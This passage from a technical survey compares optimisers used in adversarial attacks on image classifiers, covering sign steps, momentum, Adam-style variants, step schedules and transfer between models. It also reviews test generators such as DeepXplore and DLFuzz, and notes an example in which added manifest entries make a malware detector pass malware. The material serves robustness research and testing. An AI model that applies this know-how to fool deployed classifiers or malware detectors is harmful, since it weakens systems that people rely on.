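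The advantage also shrinks as the number of steps grows. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 5, 10 and 20 steps at a budget of 16/255, and at 20 steps the sign rule did almost as well as the unclipped record. The clipped raw gradient improved little with more steps.

Sign steps are also far easier to tune. Their grid of step sizes ran from a fifth of the budget to twice the budget, a factor of ten. The grid for raw gradients ran from 1 to at least 30,000, because input gradients are small and their size varies between networks. An attacker who gets one guess at the step size for a new model is much more likely to guess well with the sign rule.

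### A sign method that shortens its own steps

I-FGSM can't settle on a peak with a fixed step, but it can if the step shrinks at the right time. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, shrinks the step automatically. It starts with a large step and checks progress at set points in the run. If too few steps since the last check have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best input found so far. The early steps explore the permitted region and the later ones refine the result, without the user having to choose the step size α.

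A simplified version of this rule repairs the one-variable example, in which the loss peaks at a change of 0.07 and I-FGSM alternates between 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose that the search halves its step whenever the loss falls, and returns to the best point so far:

| Step | Step size | Moves to | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.9600 | keep |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.9100 | return to 0.05, halve |
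| 3 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 1.9975 | keep |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.9600 | return to 0.075, halve |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 1.9944 | return to 0.075, halve |
| 6 | 0.00625 | 0.06875 | 1.9998 | keep |

After six steps the search is within 0.00125 of the peak, using only the sign of the gradient. AdaGrad came within 0.002 in three steps, so the adaptive rule is faster here, but 100 steps in an attack are enough for either method.

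A schedule of this kind deals with oscillation, but it can't restore the information lost by keeping only the signs of the gradient. For example, in the two-variable function of Karimireddy and colleagues, sign steps of any size leave the sum of the variables unchanged.

Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with steps from their own method and attacked 11 networks. This lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.33 points on ten of them and left it unchanged on the other. They consider this a considerable effect for a change to two steps. The result also suggests that better early steps add little to a long, well-scheduled sign attack, but it doesn't show what a different rule would achieve over all 100 steps.

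### Tuning the loss, optimiser and schedule together

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) compared Adam and gradient descent under several losses and schedules. It started from the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the model. FMN repeatedly updates the input within a limit on the size of the change, then lowers the limit if the input fools the model and raises it if not.

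They tuned the step size and other settings separately for each combination and attacked nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the mean accuracy at a budget of 8/255. "Score gap" is the difference between the correct class's raw score and the highest other score, and "cross-entropy" is the usual classification loss.

| Step schedule | Score gap, gradient descent | Score gap, Adam | Cross-entropy, gradient descent | Cross-entropy, Adam |
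|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 67% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| Cosine decay with restarts | 68% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| Cuts at set steps | 68% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
| Cuts when progress stops | 67% | 64% | 90% | 96% |

With the score gap as the loss, Adam is ahead by one to three points under all four schedules, but with cross-entropy it is behind by four to six points under three of them. The choice of loss changes the result by 16 to 32 points. These scores come from the tuning stage, which used only 100 images, so a one-point lead means little.

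Adam's best result also depended on its learning-rate schedule. The tuned learning rates for that result ranged from 4.1 to 9.6. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so steps of that size exceed the valid range, and the schedule had to reduce them several times before the search could converge.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 12 robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The optimisers to choose from were gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and AdaMax, a variant of Adam that divides by a decaying maximum of past gradients instead of a root mean square. The paper also added a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the score gap by another gap between scores, so multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

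For each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, the search ran 32 trials to find the settings that gave the smallest median change. The next table shows the best result for each network, along with the best result from the other kind of optimiser (gradient descent or the two adaptive rules). Changes are in grey levels.

| Network | Winner | Median change | Best of the other kind | Median change |
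|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, WideResNet-70-16 | Gradient descent | 12.26 | AdaMax | 12.28 |
| M2, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent | 12.25 | Adam | 12.44 |
| M3, WideResNet-70-16 | Adam | 12.94 | Gradient descent | 13.00 |
| M4, WideResNet-106-16 | Adam | 13.13 | Gradient descent | 13.19 |
| M5, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent | 13.20 | Adam | 13.32 |
| M6, WideResNet-70-16 | Gradient descent | 12.12 | Adam | 12.16 |
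| M7, ResNet-152 | Gradient descent | 12.75 | Adam | 12.79 |
| M8, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent | 11.59 | AdaMax | 11.80 |
| M9, ResNet-18 | Gradient descent | 11.11 | Adam | 11.27 |
| M10, ImageNet | Gradient descent | 4.11 | AdaMax | 4.34 |
| M11, ImageNet | AdaMax | 3.17 | Gradient descent | 3.99 |
| M12, ImageNet | Gradient descent | 3.65 | AdaMax | 3.68 |

Gradient descent did best on nine networks, Adam on two and AdaMax on one. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the margin was always under 2%. But on M11, gradient descent needed a change 26% larger than AdaMax did.

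The label "gradient descent" is misleading here, because under an L-infinity budget this version of FMN replaces the gradient with its sign before passing it to the optimiser. Gradient descent therefore takes sign steps with momentum. Adam and AdaMax receive the same signs, so apart from a small weight-decay term, every nonzero input to them is +1 or −1. Their records of gradient size stay close to 1, and dividing by them changes almost nothing. Adam is then little more than another way of averaging recent signs, which may be why the scores are so close. We can't tell from this experiment whether Adam's separate scaling of each component helps.

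The configurations differed in more than the optimiser. Gradient descent had a step schedule, while Adam and AdaMax kept a fixed learning rate. On four networks (M4, M9, M10 and M12), the two configurations in the table also used different losses.

Mura and colleagues then ran the three best configurations for each CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 fresh images. At a budget of 8/255, the best gradient-descent and best adaptive configurations left accuracies within half a point of each other on eight of the nine networks. Adam had done best in tuning on M3 and M4, but in the final test gradient descent left lower accuracy on both, by 0.3 and 0.4 points. On M9, gradient descent left 59.6% accuracy, against 61.6% for the best adaptive configuration.

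Tuning had a larger effect than the optimiser. The original FMN attack, with its default settings and the score-gap loss, left these networks' accuracy 2.1 to 3.9 points higher than the best tuned configuration did. Most of the winning configurations used the DLR loss. Cross-entropy, which had done badly in the 2023 tests, reached the top three on two networks, so its earlier failure was probably partly due to tuning or to how the gradient was handled.

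The best tuned configuration also did slightly better than Auto-PGD. It left accuracy 0.1 to 1.4 points lower on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on all three ImageNet networks. Auto-PGD was ahead by 0.2 points on the other two CIFAR-10 networks. Part of the lead may come from choosing the best of three configurations on the test images themselves, while Auto-PGD had the best of two. Unlike Auto-PGD, these configurations have to be tuned for each new model. Tuning one took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on 128 images.

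### Larger tests and the gap on Adadelta

Much of the older literature compares whole attacks under unequal conditions. In response, *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best solution. It covers more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and finds that very few outperform all the rest. The attacks differ in more than their optimiser, so a high rank is evidence for the whole attack rather than for its optimiser alone.

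*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) is better suited to separating the effects of an attack's parts. It builds attacks by combining gradient descent or Adam with different losses, norms and other components, so many pairs of its attacks differ only in the optimiser.

Sign steps with an adaptive schedule remain in use. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Auto-PGD to produce the altered images for training robust networks, and compares optimisers for adjusting the networks' weights. After training with an L-infinity attack, a PreActResNet-18 network reached 45.81% accuracy under that kind of attack with stochastic gradient descent, and 39.64% with AdamW, a relative of Adam. This result is not evidence against Adam for attacks, because the optimisers were used to train the defender's network.

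None of the comparisons above include Adadelta. Searches of the literature found no controlled test of it against sign steps or Adam for changing inputs, though one may exist. The most similar methods found are the AdaGrad attacks in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, which also proposes variants that use a moving average of past gradients. These all keep a step size α, so they don't test Adadelta's use of an average of past changes.

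Adadelta's step sizes suggest how it would perform in a test. With Zeiler's MNIST settings and large gradients, it moves a pixel by about 0.0045 per step, so it would need seven steps to cross a budget of 8/255, which would be competitive. But when gradients are far below 0.0045, Adadelta behaves like a plain gradient step with a step size of 1, the smallest value in the grid that Yang and colleagues searched for raw gradients. On networks like theirs, Adadelta with its usual settings would probably barely move the image.

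A fair test would therefore have to tune κ as carefully as α for the other rules, and report results after both ten and several hundred steps, because Adadelta's steps start small and grow. It would also have to pass Adadelta the raw gradient. If it passed only the gradient's signs, as Mura and colleagues did with Adam, Adadelta would have no differences in gradient size to correct.

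## Which optimiser's inputs also fool other models

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can change an input using another model, the surrogate, and then try it on the target. The attack transfers if the target mislabels the input too. Momentum has the strongest evidence of improving transfer. In four papers, adding it to I-FGSM roughly doubled the share of images that fooled the target. Adam-style variants have usually raised that share by a few more percentage points, but mostly in tests by the people who proposed them.

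### Fitting one model too closely

An attack that fools the surrogate model more often can fool the target model less often. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs using Inception v3 as the surrogate, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 27.5%. A single FGSM step fooled Inception v3 on 72.2% and Inception v4 on 32.1%.

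Yin and colleagues compare this with overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. In an attack, the pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. The analogy suggests that using several surrogates should help, as more training data does, and it did in their tests against three networks trained to resist adversarial images. MI-FGSM, the momentum version of I-FGSM, fooled these networks on 22.2% of images on average with the best single surrogate, and on 39.5% with four together.

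The analogy with training has led to opposite predictions about Adam, so it doesn't show which optimiser to use. Yin and colleagues expected Adam to improve transfer because it works well in training. Wang, Liu and Chang (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Examples by AdaBelief Optimizer*, expected the opposite because networks trained with Adam often do worse on new data than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

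The three-input classifier shows how transfer can succeed or fail. Let it be the surrogate, and let the target be a second model with the score

t = 0.2a − 0.6b + 0.6c + 0.1

The target also labels the seed positive, with t = 0.14. The smallest L2 change that fools the surrogate is almost entirely in a, which has little effect on t, so t falls only to 0.099. I-FGSM changes all three inputs by the same amount to reach (0.05, 0.65, 0.35), where t is −0.07.

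This works because the coefficients have the same signs in both models. If the target's coefficient for c were −0.6, and its constant were 0.7 to keep t at 0.14 for the seed, I-FGSM's point would give t = 0.11 and the attack would fail. The surrogate's coefficient for c is only 0.02, so a slightly different training run could easily have made it negative. Sign steps therefore spread the change to components that may matter to the target, but in directions that may be specific to the surrogate.

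### What momentum adds

MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the current gradient with a running sum:

g ← μg + ∇J(x)/‖∇J(x)‖₁

x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives, gives every step the same total weight, even when the raw gradients differ widely in size. The usual settings are μ = 1, which keeps earlier gradients at full weight, and α = ε/T for T steps.

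Suppose a pixel's normalised derivatives over three steps are 3, −1 and 2, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up, so it ends one step above where it began. MI-FGSM uses the running sum, which is 3, then 2, then 4, so it moves the pixel up three times.

In Yin and colleagues' test, momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 27.5% to 54.3%. The usual explanation is that summing gradients steadies the direction of the search and helps it leave poor local peaks. Directions that persist from step to step may also be more likely to reflect something other models have learned.

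Momentum does not help the search settle on a peak. In the one-variable example with α = 0.05, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 swings between 0 and 0.15, while I-FGSM stays between 0.05 and 0.10.

Part of the gain may come from a larger change to the image, because momentum makes pixels reverse direction less often, so more of them reach the edge of the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images, to measure how much altered images differ from the originals. With a budget of 8/255, momentum raised the ResNet-34-to-Inception v3 transfer rate from 20.6% to 36.8% and the FID from 11.7 to 30.3.

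### Adapting Adam

If an attacker puts Adam's ratio m/√v inside the sign function, dividing by √v has no effect on the direction, because √v is positive and the ratio has the same sign as m. Yin and colleagues therefore dropped the sign function.

The Adam iterative method keeps Adam's two moving averages but computes them from L1-normalised gradients. It rescales the whole step, m/(√v + κ), to a chosen Euclidean length, then clips each pixel to the L-infinity budget. For an image with N components, the step lengths add up to ε√N, the length of a single change that moves every component by ε.

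The method also uses Adam's bias corrections to schedule step lengths, with the length of step t proportional to √(1 − β₂^t)/(1 − β₁^t). With the method's decay rates of β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the first of ten steps makes up 19.6% of the total length and the last makes up 6.5%.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the method fooled Inception v4 on 60.7% of images, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM on all 24 combinations of surrogate and target, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. However, Yin and colleagues tuned the method's decay rates on transfer from Inception v3 to two of the reported targets, including Inception v4, while MI-FGSM kept its standard μ. The 6.4-point gain is for one of the pairs used for tuning. With the other three surrogates, the gain never exceeded 4.3 points.

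Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, softened the sign function instead of dropping it. Their method, AI-FGTM, uses

m ← m + μ₁g and v ← v + μ₂g²

x ← clip(x + α_t · tanh(λm/(√v + κ)))

where g is the current gradient. This keeps Adam's ratio but replaces its moving averages with running sums. Tanh is close to 1 or −1 when the ratio is large and close to its own input when the ratio is small, so pixels with conflicting gradients move less. With their settings (μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1.9 and λ = 1.3), a pixel with gradients of +1, +1 and −1 takes a third step of 0.67α_t. The sign of the same running sum would give a full α_t.

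Their steps grow from 5.7% of the budget at the first to 11.9% at the tenth. Zou and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a version of MI-FGSM that also resizes the image at random and blurs the gradient. The table shows average results against six defended models, with four undefended models as surrogates and a budget of 16 grey levels.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean change per pixel value, in grey levels |
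|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0% | 10.46 |
| With tanh | 82.4% | 9.14 |
| With Adam | 83.6% | 9.20 |
| With both | 83.1% | 7.86 |
| With both and less blur | 86.5% | 7.82 |
| With both, less blur and growing steps | 88.0% | 8.11 |

Adam and tanh together account for only 1.1 of the 6.0 points gained. They helped mainly by making the attack less visible, reducing the average change by a quarter without reducing success.

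### AdaBelief and AdaMI

AdaBelief is a version of Adam that divides by the square root of a moving average of (g − m)² instead of g², where g is the gradient and m is its moving average. Its steps are therefore longer when g stays close to m. Wang and colleagues built an attack based on AdaBelief that keeps Adam's bias corrections and AMSGrad's rule of using the largest average so far, then applies the sign function to the result.

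The sign function cancels AdaBelief's divisor, as it would cancel Adam's. The attack therefore follows the sign of an average of raw gradients, with steps that shrink over time. It may well transfer better than MI-FGSM, but any gain must come from the step sizes, the decay rate or the lack of L1 normalisation.

Yin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with a budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps, though on different images:

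| Attack | Yin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 54.3% | 51.4% |
| Adam iterative method | 60.7% | 44.7%, with sign added |
| AdaBelief variant | not tested | 55.2% |

The Adam method beats MI-FGSM in one test and loses to it in the other. The two tests used different versions of the method, so the loss isn't a failed replication. Wang and colleagues considered the missing sign function unreasonable and put it back, which removed Adam's separate scaling of each pixel and left little more than MI-FGSM with a different step schedule. Even this version beat MI-FGSM on four of five targets when Inception v4 was the surrogate, so a ranking based on one surrogate may not hold for another.

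AdaMI, which *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* proposed in December 2025, does scale each component separately:

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

x ← clip(x + α_t · g/√(v + κ))

Here g is MI-FGSM's running sum. AdaMI computes v from this sum, whereas Adam would use the current gradient. With β = 0 and a negligible κ, the ratio becomes sign(g), so AdaMI moves in the same direction as MI-FGSM, just as AdaGrad without a record of earlier steps moves in the same direction as I-FGSM. AdaMI's step size, α/√t, doesn't depend on the total number of steps, so the attacker can stop at any point.

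The paper tested AdaMI on 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target:

| Attack | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 11.7 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI with v from current gradients | 37.8% | 37.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 34.6 |

AdaMI gained 1.6 points over MI-FGSM but changed the images more. One reason may be that its first step is larger than α because, like RMSProp, it doesn't correct v for starting at zero. According to the paper, MI-FGSM may do better with few steps.

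### Steps that can only shrink

Tao and colleagues found in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (February 2026) that more steps can make transfer worse. With a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM's transfer rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 fell from 37.1% at step 2 to 15.5% at step 20. Yin and colleagues had also found that transfer fell as they allowed more steps, for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and their Adam method.

Tao and colleagues blame oscillation, and suggest in their supplementary material that overfitting to the surrogate could also contribute. The size of the change could contribute too. If each of T steps changed a pixel by ε/T and the pixel's gradient signs were random, its typical final change would be ε/√T, or 0.71ε for two steps and 0.22ε for twenty. Real gradient signs are not random, but any reversals leave the pixel short of its limit, ε. More steps may therefore make the change smaller as well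 as more specialised to the surrogate.

Their remedy is to let each component's effective step size fall but never rise. For a sign step on the running sum m, that size is α/|m_i|, so the new rule keeps the smallest value of 1/|m_i| so far:

d_i ← min(1/|m_i|, previous d_i)

x_i ← clip(x_i + α_t · d_i · m_i)

If |m_i| is 2, then 4, then 1, MI-FGSM takes three steps of α, while the new rule, with a large starting value of d_i, takes steps of α, α and 0.25α. As in AMSGrad, a component that once had a large value takes shorter steps when that value falls.

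The published algorithm starts every d_i at 1, which can't have produced the measured results. In a 224 by 224 colour image, the components of an L1-normalised gradient average about 0.000007 in absolute value. This makes 1/|m_i| far greater than 1, so d_i would stay at 1 and each step would hardly change the image. The code presumably uses a different starting value or scale.

Tao and colleagues prove that the momentum version, MDCS-MI, converges at the rate O(1/√T):

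J(x*) − J(x̄_T) ≤ C/√T

Here x* is the best permitted input, x̄_T is the average of the inputs visited over T steps, and C is a constant. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. The proof requires step sizes proportional to 1/√t and a momentum factor that decays towards zero. It also requires the loss to be concave within the budget, meaning that it curves downwards and has no separate lower peaks.

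They call this concavity assumption mild because a successful attack has a higher loss than its seed and the search covers only a small region. But a loss can rise without being concave. The logistic loss of the three-input classifier curves upwards everywhere, so the assumption is false even for that model. AdaMI's convergence proof relies on the same assumption.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using a constant α_t and returning the last input instead of the average. More importantly, the theorem concerns the surrogate's loss, and an input that raises this loss further does not necessarily fool other models more often. Auto-PGD shrinks its steps automatically, but in the AdaMI paper's test it fooled Inception v3 on 20.8% of images, compared with 20.6% for I-FGSM.

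With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten steps, adding the MDCS rule to MI-FGSM (MDCS-MI) raised its success rate on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. Across six target models, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points and were smallest on two vision transformers. Adding the rule to MEF, a stronger attack, raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 91.2% to 93.4% but lowered it on the transformer ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%.

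Some of the gain over MI-FGSM may come from a larger base step. Tao and colleagues used a grid search and set it to between two and four times ε/T, while MI-FGSM kept ε/T. Step size is less likely to explain the gain in their tests on systems that match images with captions, because they list the same step size, 2/255, for all the attacks. In those tests, adding the rule to the SA-AET attack raised its success rate at disrupting the search for an image's caption from 25.2% to 33.4% for one pair of models.

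### How much the optimiser contributes

The evidence that momentum improves transfer is fairly strong. Four papers, each proposing its own improvement on MI-FGSM, found that momentum raised I-FGSM's transfer by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 on the pairs above. These results are not fully independent, because the papers on AdaMI and decaying steps share some researchers.

The case for adaptive scaling is weaker. Most of the results come from its developers' own tests, usually with ten steps and about 1,000 images. For a success rate near 40%, the sampling error is about three points either way. Comparing attacks on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but AdaMI's gain of 1.6 points is still small. Most of the methods also change the step schedule as well as the direction. Yin and colleagues report better transfer with shrinking steps and Zou and colleagues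 with growing ones, so neither schedule is clearly better.

None of these comparisons is an independent benchmark that changes only the optimiser, though such a benchmark may exist. These papers don't test Adadelta. Tao and colleagues cite recent work that warns against comparing attacks by matching only their L-infinity budgets, since attacks with equal budgets can change images by very different amounts.

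Other parts of the attack can matter much more than the optimiser. In Tao and colleagues' tests, randomly resizing and padding the image gave 57.1% transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, compared with 41.3% for MDCS-MI. OPS, an attack that averages gradients over many transformed and slightly altered copies of the image, reached 98.2%, and adding decaying steps raised this to 99.1%. OPS uses much more computation, because each step needs many gradient computations and a step of MI-FGSM needs only one. An attacker who can run those extra computations would gain far more from them than from replacing MI-FGSM's update rule.

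## Generating tests for neuron coverage and disagreement between models

An attacker who uses a surrogate to attack a hidden model needs an input that fools both. A tester who has several models for the same task can use an input that fools only one of them, because when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for such inputs and also tries to activate neurons earlier tests left inactive.

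Later generators changed the number of models, the choice of neurons and how the search reuses promising inputs. The five generators below all use simple gradient steps in their published algorithms, without Adam or Adadelta. Most of them take few steps or stop at the first error, so an optimiser that converges accurately on a maximum would help them little. It is doubtful whether activating more neurons exposes more errors.

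### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore needs the weights of at least two trained models and a set of seed inputs, which can be unlabelled. It takes a seed that every model puts in the same class c and picks one model, j, at random. It then repeats four steps until model j disagrees with the others:

1. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
2. Compute the gradient of a joint objective with respect to the input.
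3. Alter the gradient so that the next step produces a valid input.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step size and add it to the input.

The search saves the resulting input as a test, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. The objective is

J(x) = Σ F_k(x) − λ₁ · F_j(x) + λ₂ · f(x)

where F_k(x) is the probability that model k gives to class c, the sum covers every model except j, and f(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. Raising J keeps the other models' answers in place while it pushes model j away from class c and activates the neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two aims.

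The disagreement acts as the oracle, so nobody has to label the test, but the search cannot find mistakes that all the models share.

Disagreements between very similar models are also hard to find. Pei and colleagues compared a small MNIST network with variants of it. The search took about 70 iterations on average when the two networks differed by one filter per layer, and 616 when their training sets differed by 100 of the 60,000 images. When the training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 iterations.

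### Constraints and the update rule

Without constraints, DeepXplore uses plain gradient ascent, x ← x + s · G, where G is the gradient and s is the step size. The paper does not mention normalising the gradient, although the released code may include it.

The constraints can change the update considerably. For images, a tester can choose among three:

- Lighting: every pixel changes by the same amount, and the mean of the gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker.
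- Occlusion: only the pixels inside one small rectangle change.
- Dirt on the lens: several tiny patches change, and they can only get darker.

As the paper describes it, the lighting constraint turns the update into x ← x + s · sign(mean(G)). Like I-FGSM, this update takes a step of fixed size, but it uses one sign for the whole image. Pei and colleagues used only this constraint in their image experiments, apart from a set of example pictures, so those experiments provide little evidence of how well raw gradient steps work.

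Two small models show how the rules differ. The first is the three-input classifier, with the score s = 2a − 0.2b + 0.02c, and the second is the target from the transfer example, with t = 0.2a − 0.6b + 0.6c + 0.1. Both label the seed (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) positive. If DeepXplore picks the first model as the one whose answer should change, with λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the gradient of the objective at the seed is about (−0.438, −0.100, 0.144). The joint search therefore lowers b and raises c, whereas an attack on the first model alone would do the opposite, because b and c affect the second model's score more and that model's answer should stay positive.

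The table shows the result of four steps, with a step size of 0.1 for the raw gradient and 0.05 for the other two rules.

| Rule | Change in a, b and c | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | −0.178, −0.040, +0.058 | −0.037 | 0.163 |
| Sign of each component | −0.2, −0.2, +0.2 | −0.046 | 0.340 |
| Lighting constraint | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.054 | 0.100 |

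All three rules produce a disagreement on the fourth step. The sign rule gives the second model much higher confidence in its answer, but its change to the input has an L2 norm of 0.346, compared with 0.191 for the raw gradient. Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 would nearly match the sign rule, because these gradients hardly vary from step to step.

The update rules could differ more on large networks. DeepXplore's objective uses class probabilities, and Carlini and Wagner found that these barely change with the input when a model is confident. Raw gradient steps would then be tiny, while sign and Adam steps would stay close to full size.

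However, neither sign steps nor Adam can correct a bad choice of λ₂, because both act on the gradient after the search has added its terms together. If the disagreement terms give a pixel a derivative of 0.01 and the weighted coverage term gives it −0.1, the sum is −0.09, and the sign rule moves the pixel a full step in the direction that increases coverage, even though this reduces disagreement.

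The best step size varied widely between datasets. On ImageNet, finding the first disagreement took 9.3 seconds with s = 0.01, 1.06 seconds with s = 10 and 6.66 seconds with s = 100. On MNIST, s = 0.01 was the fastest of the five values tried, at 0.19 seconds, and s = 10 took 0.62 seconds. On road images, the time stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds over the whole range, so it probably depended mostly on something other than the step size.

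Step size does not apply to Android apps, because their features are either present or absent. DeepXplore may only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. A malicious app should therefore remain malicious, which gives a firmer oracle than disagreement between models. In one example, adding three entries, including permission to make phone calls, led a detector to label malware as benign.

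### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 random seeds per run.

| Data | Task | Disagreements found per model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit recognition | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet | Object recognition | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Road images | Steering | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | Malware detection | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | Malware detection | 2,000 for each |

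In one pair of road images, a model predicted a left turn for the original and a right turn, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker version. This was an error on a single image, since the model was not driving a car.

Pei and colleagues also retrained three MNIST networks after adding 100 of the generated images to the training set, labelled by majority vote among the models. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. Voting avoids labelling by hand, but it would train a network on the wrong label wherever most of the models are wrong.

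In another test, DeepXplore mislabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s. It then generated images that a network trained on this set classified as 1 and a network trained on correct labels classified as 9. Searching the mislabelled set for the closest matches to these images identified 95.6% of the mislabelled 9s. The disagreement was informative here because the sound network was known.

### What neuron coverage measures

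Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. Ten random inputs executed every line in all 15 of their models but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons, and less than 4% in the ImageNet and steering models.

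Neuron coverage varies with the kind of input. In one MNIST network with 268 neurons, two images shared about 74 active neurons when they showed the same digit and about 46 when they showed different digits.

The evidence that the coverage term improves the tests is weaker. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the term and three times without it:

| Run | Coverage without → with | "Diversity" without → with | Disagreements without → with |
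|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The paper concludes that a small rise in coverage brings a large rise in diversity, which makes up for finding fewer disagreements. But it measures diversity as the average L1 distance between each test and its own seed. A higher score shows that the tests moved farther from their seeds, which an extra term in the objective could cause by making the search take longer. The measure doesn't compare the tests with each other, so a hundred nearly identical tests would score as highly as a hundred different ones at the same distance from their seeds.

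Raising λ₂ from 0.5 to 3 also increased the time to the first disagreement on all five datasets, by 11% on the Android apps and by more on the others.

### One model and a list of seeds

Testers often have only one model, so *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares the model's prediction for the changed image with its prediction for the original. If the label differs, the tool counts an error. This assumes that the change to the image is too small to alter what it shows.

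DLFuzz changes an input to raise the probabilities of the four classes ranked just below the original one, lower the probability of the original class, and increase the outputs of ten selected neurons. By default, it selects neurons that earlier tests activated often, whereas DeepXplore selects neurons that no test has activated.

The tool also keeps a list of seeds, an idea from fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many altered inputs and building on those that reach new code. An altered image joins the list if it adds enough coverage and stays close to the original. The search later starts again from that image, so one photograph can lead to many tests.

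To save time, DLFuzz computes one gradient for each seed on the list and uses it for three steps. It can reduce this gradient to its signs, as I-FGSM does, but it cannot reverse direction between steps. In the one-variable example, where the loss peaks at 0.07, three steps of 0.05 would reach 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, whereas I-FGSM would reverse after the second step. DLFuzz checks the image after every step, so overshooting does less harm than in an attack that returns only its last input.

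Guo and colleagues ran DLFuzz and DeepXplore on 20 images for each of six models. DLFuzz produced 135% to 585% more tests, with changes about 90% smaller on average. It produced more tests partly because it continues with the other images on its list after a success, while DeepXplore leaves the seed. Its changes were smaller partly because DeepXplore's lighting changes are meant to be visible. On ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, DLFuzz needed 59% more time per test because selecting neurons took longer.

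DLFuzz keeps an image as a new seed only if its L2 distance from the original is below 0.02. The published algorithm does not apply this limit to the misclassified images it reports, whose average distances were 0.27 and 0.28 on two MNIST models. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 of these images and found none that showed something different from the original. This is reassuring, but the check was not independent because they developed DLFuzz.

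### Learning which neurons to activate

If a search can raise the activations of only ten neurons at a time, the choice of neurons may determine what it finds. Lee, Cha and colleagues found in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (2020) that no fixed strategy for choosing neurons worked well on every network. Their tool, ADAPT, learns a strategy during the test run.

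ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest 10%, and whether any test has activated it. A strategy gives every feature a weight between −1 and 1. A neuron's score is the sum of the weights of the features that apply to it, and the objective includes the ten neurons with the highest scores.

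The tool begins with 100 random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. It selects 50 that did well, favouring those that together cover the most neurons. To make a new strategy, it takes each weight from one of two selected strategies at random and adds a little noise. It repeats the cycle with 100 new strategies until time runs out.

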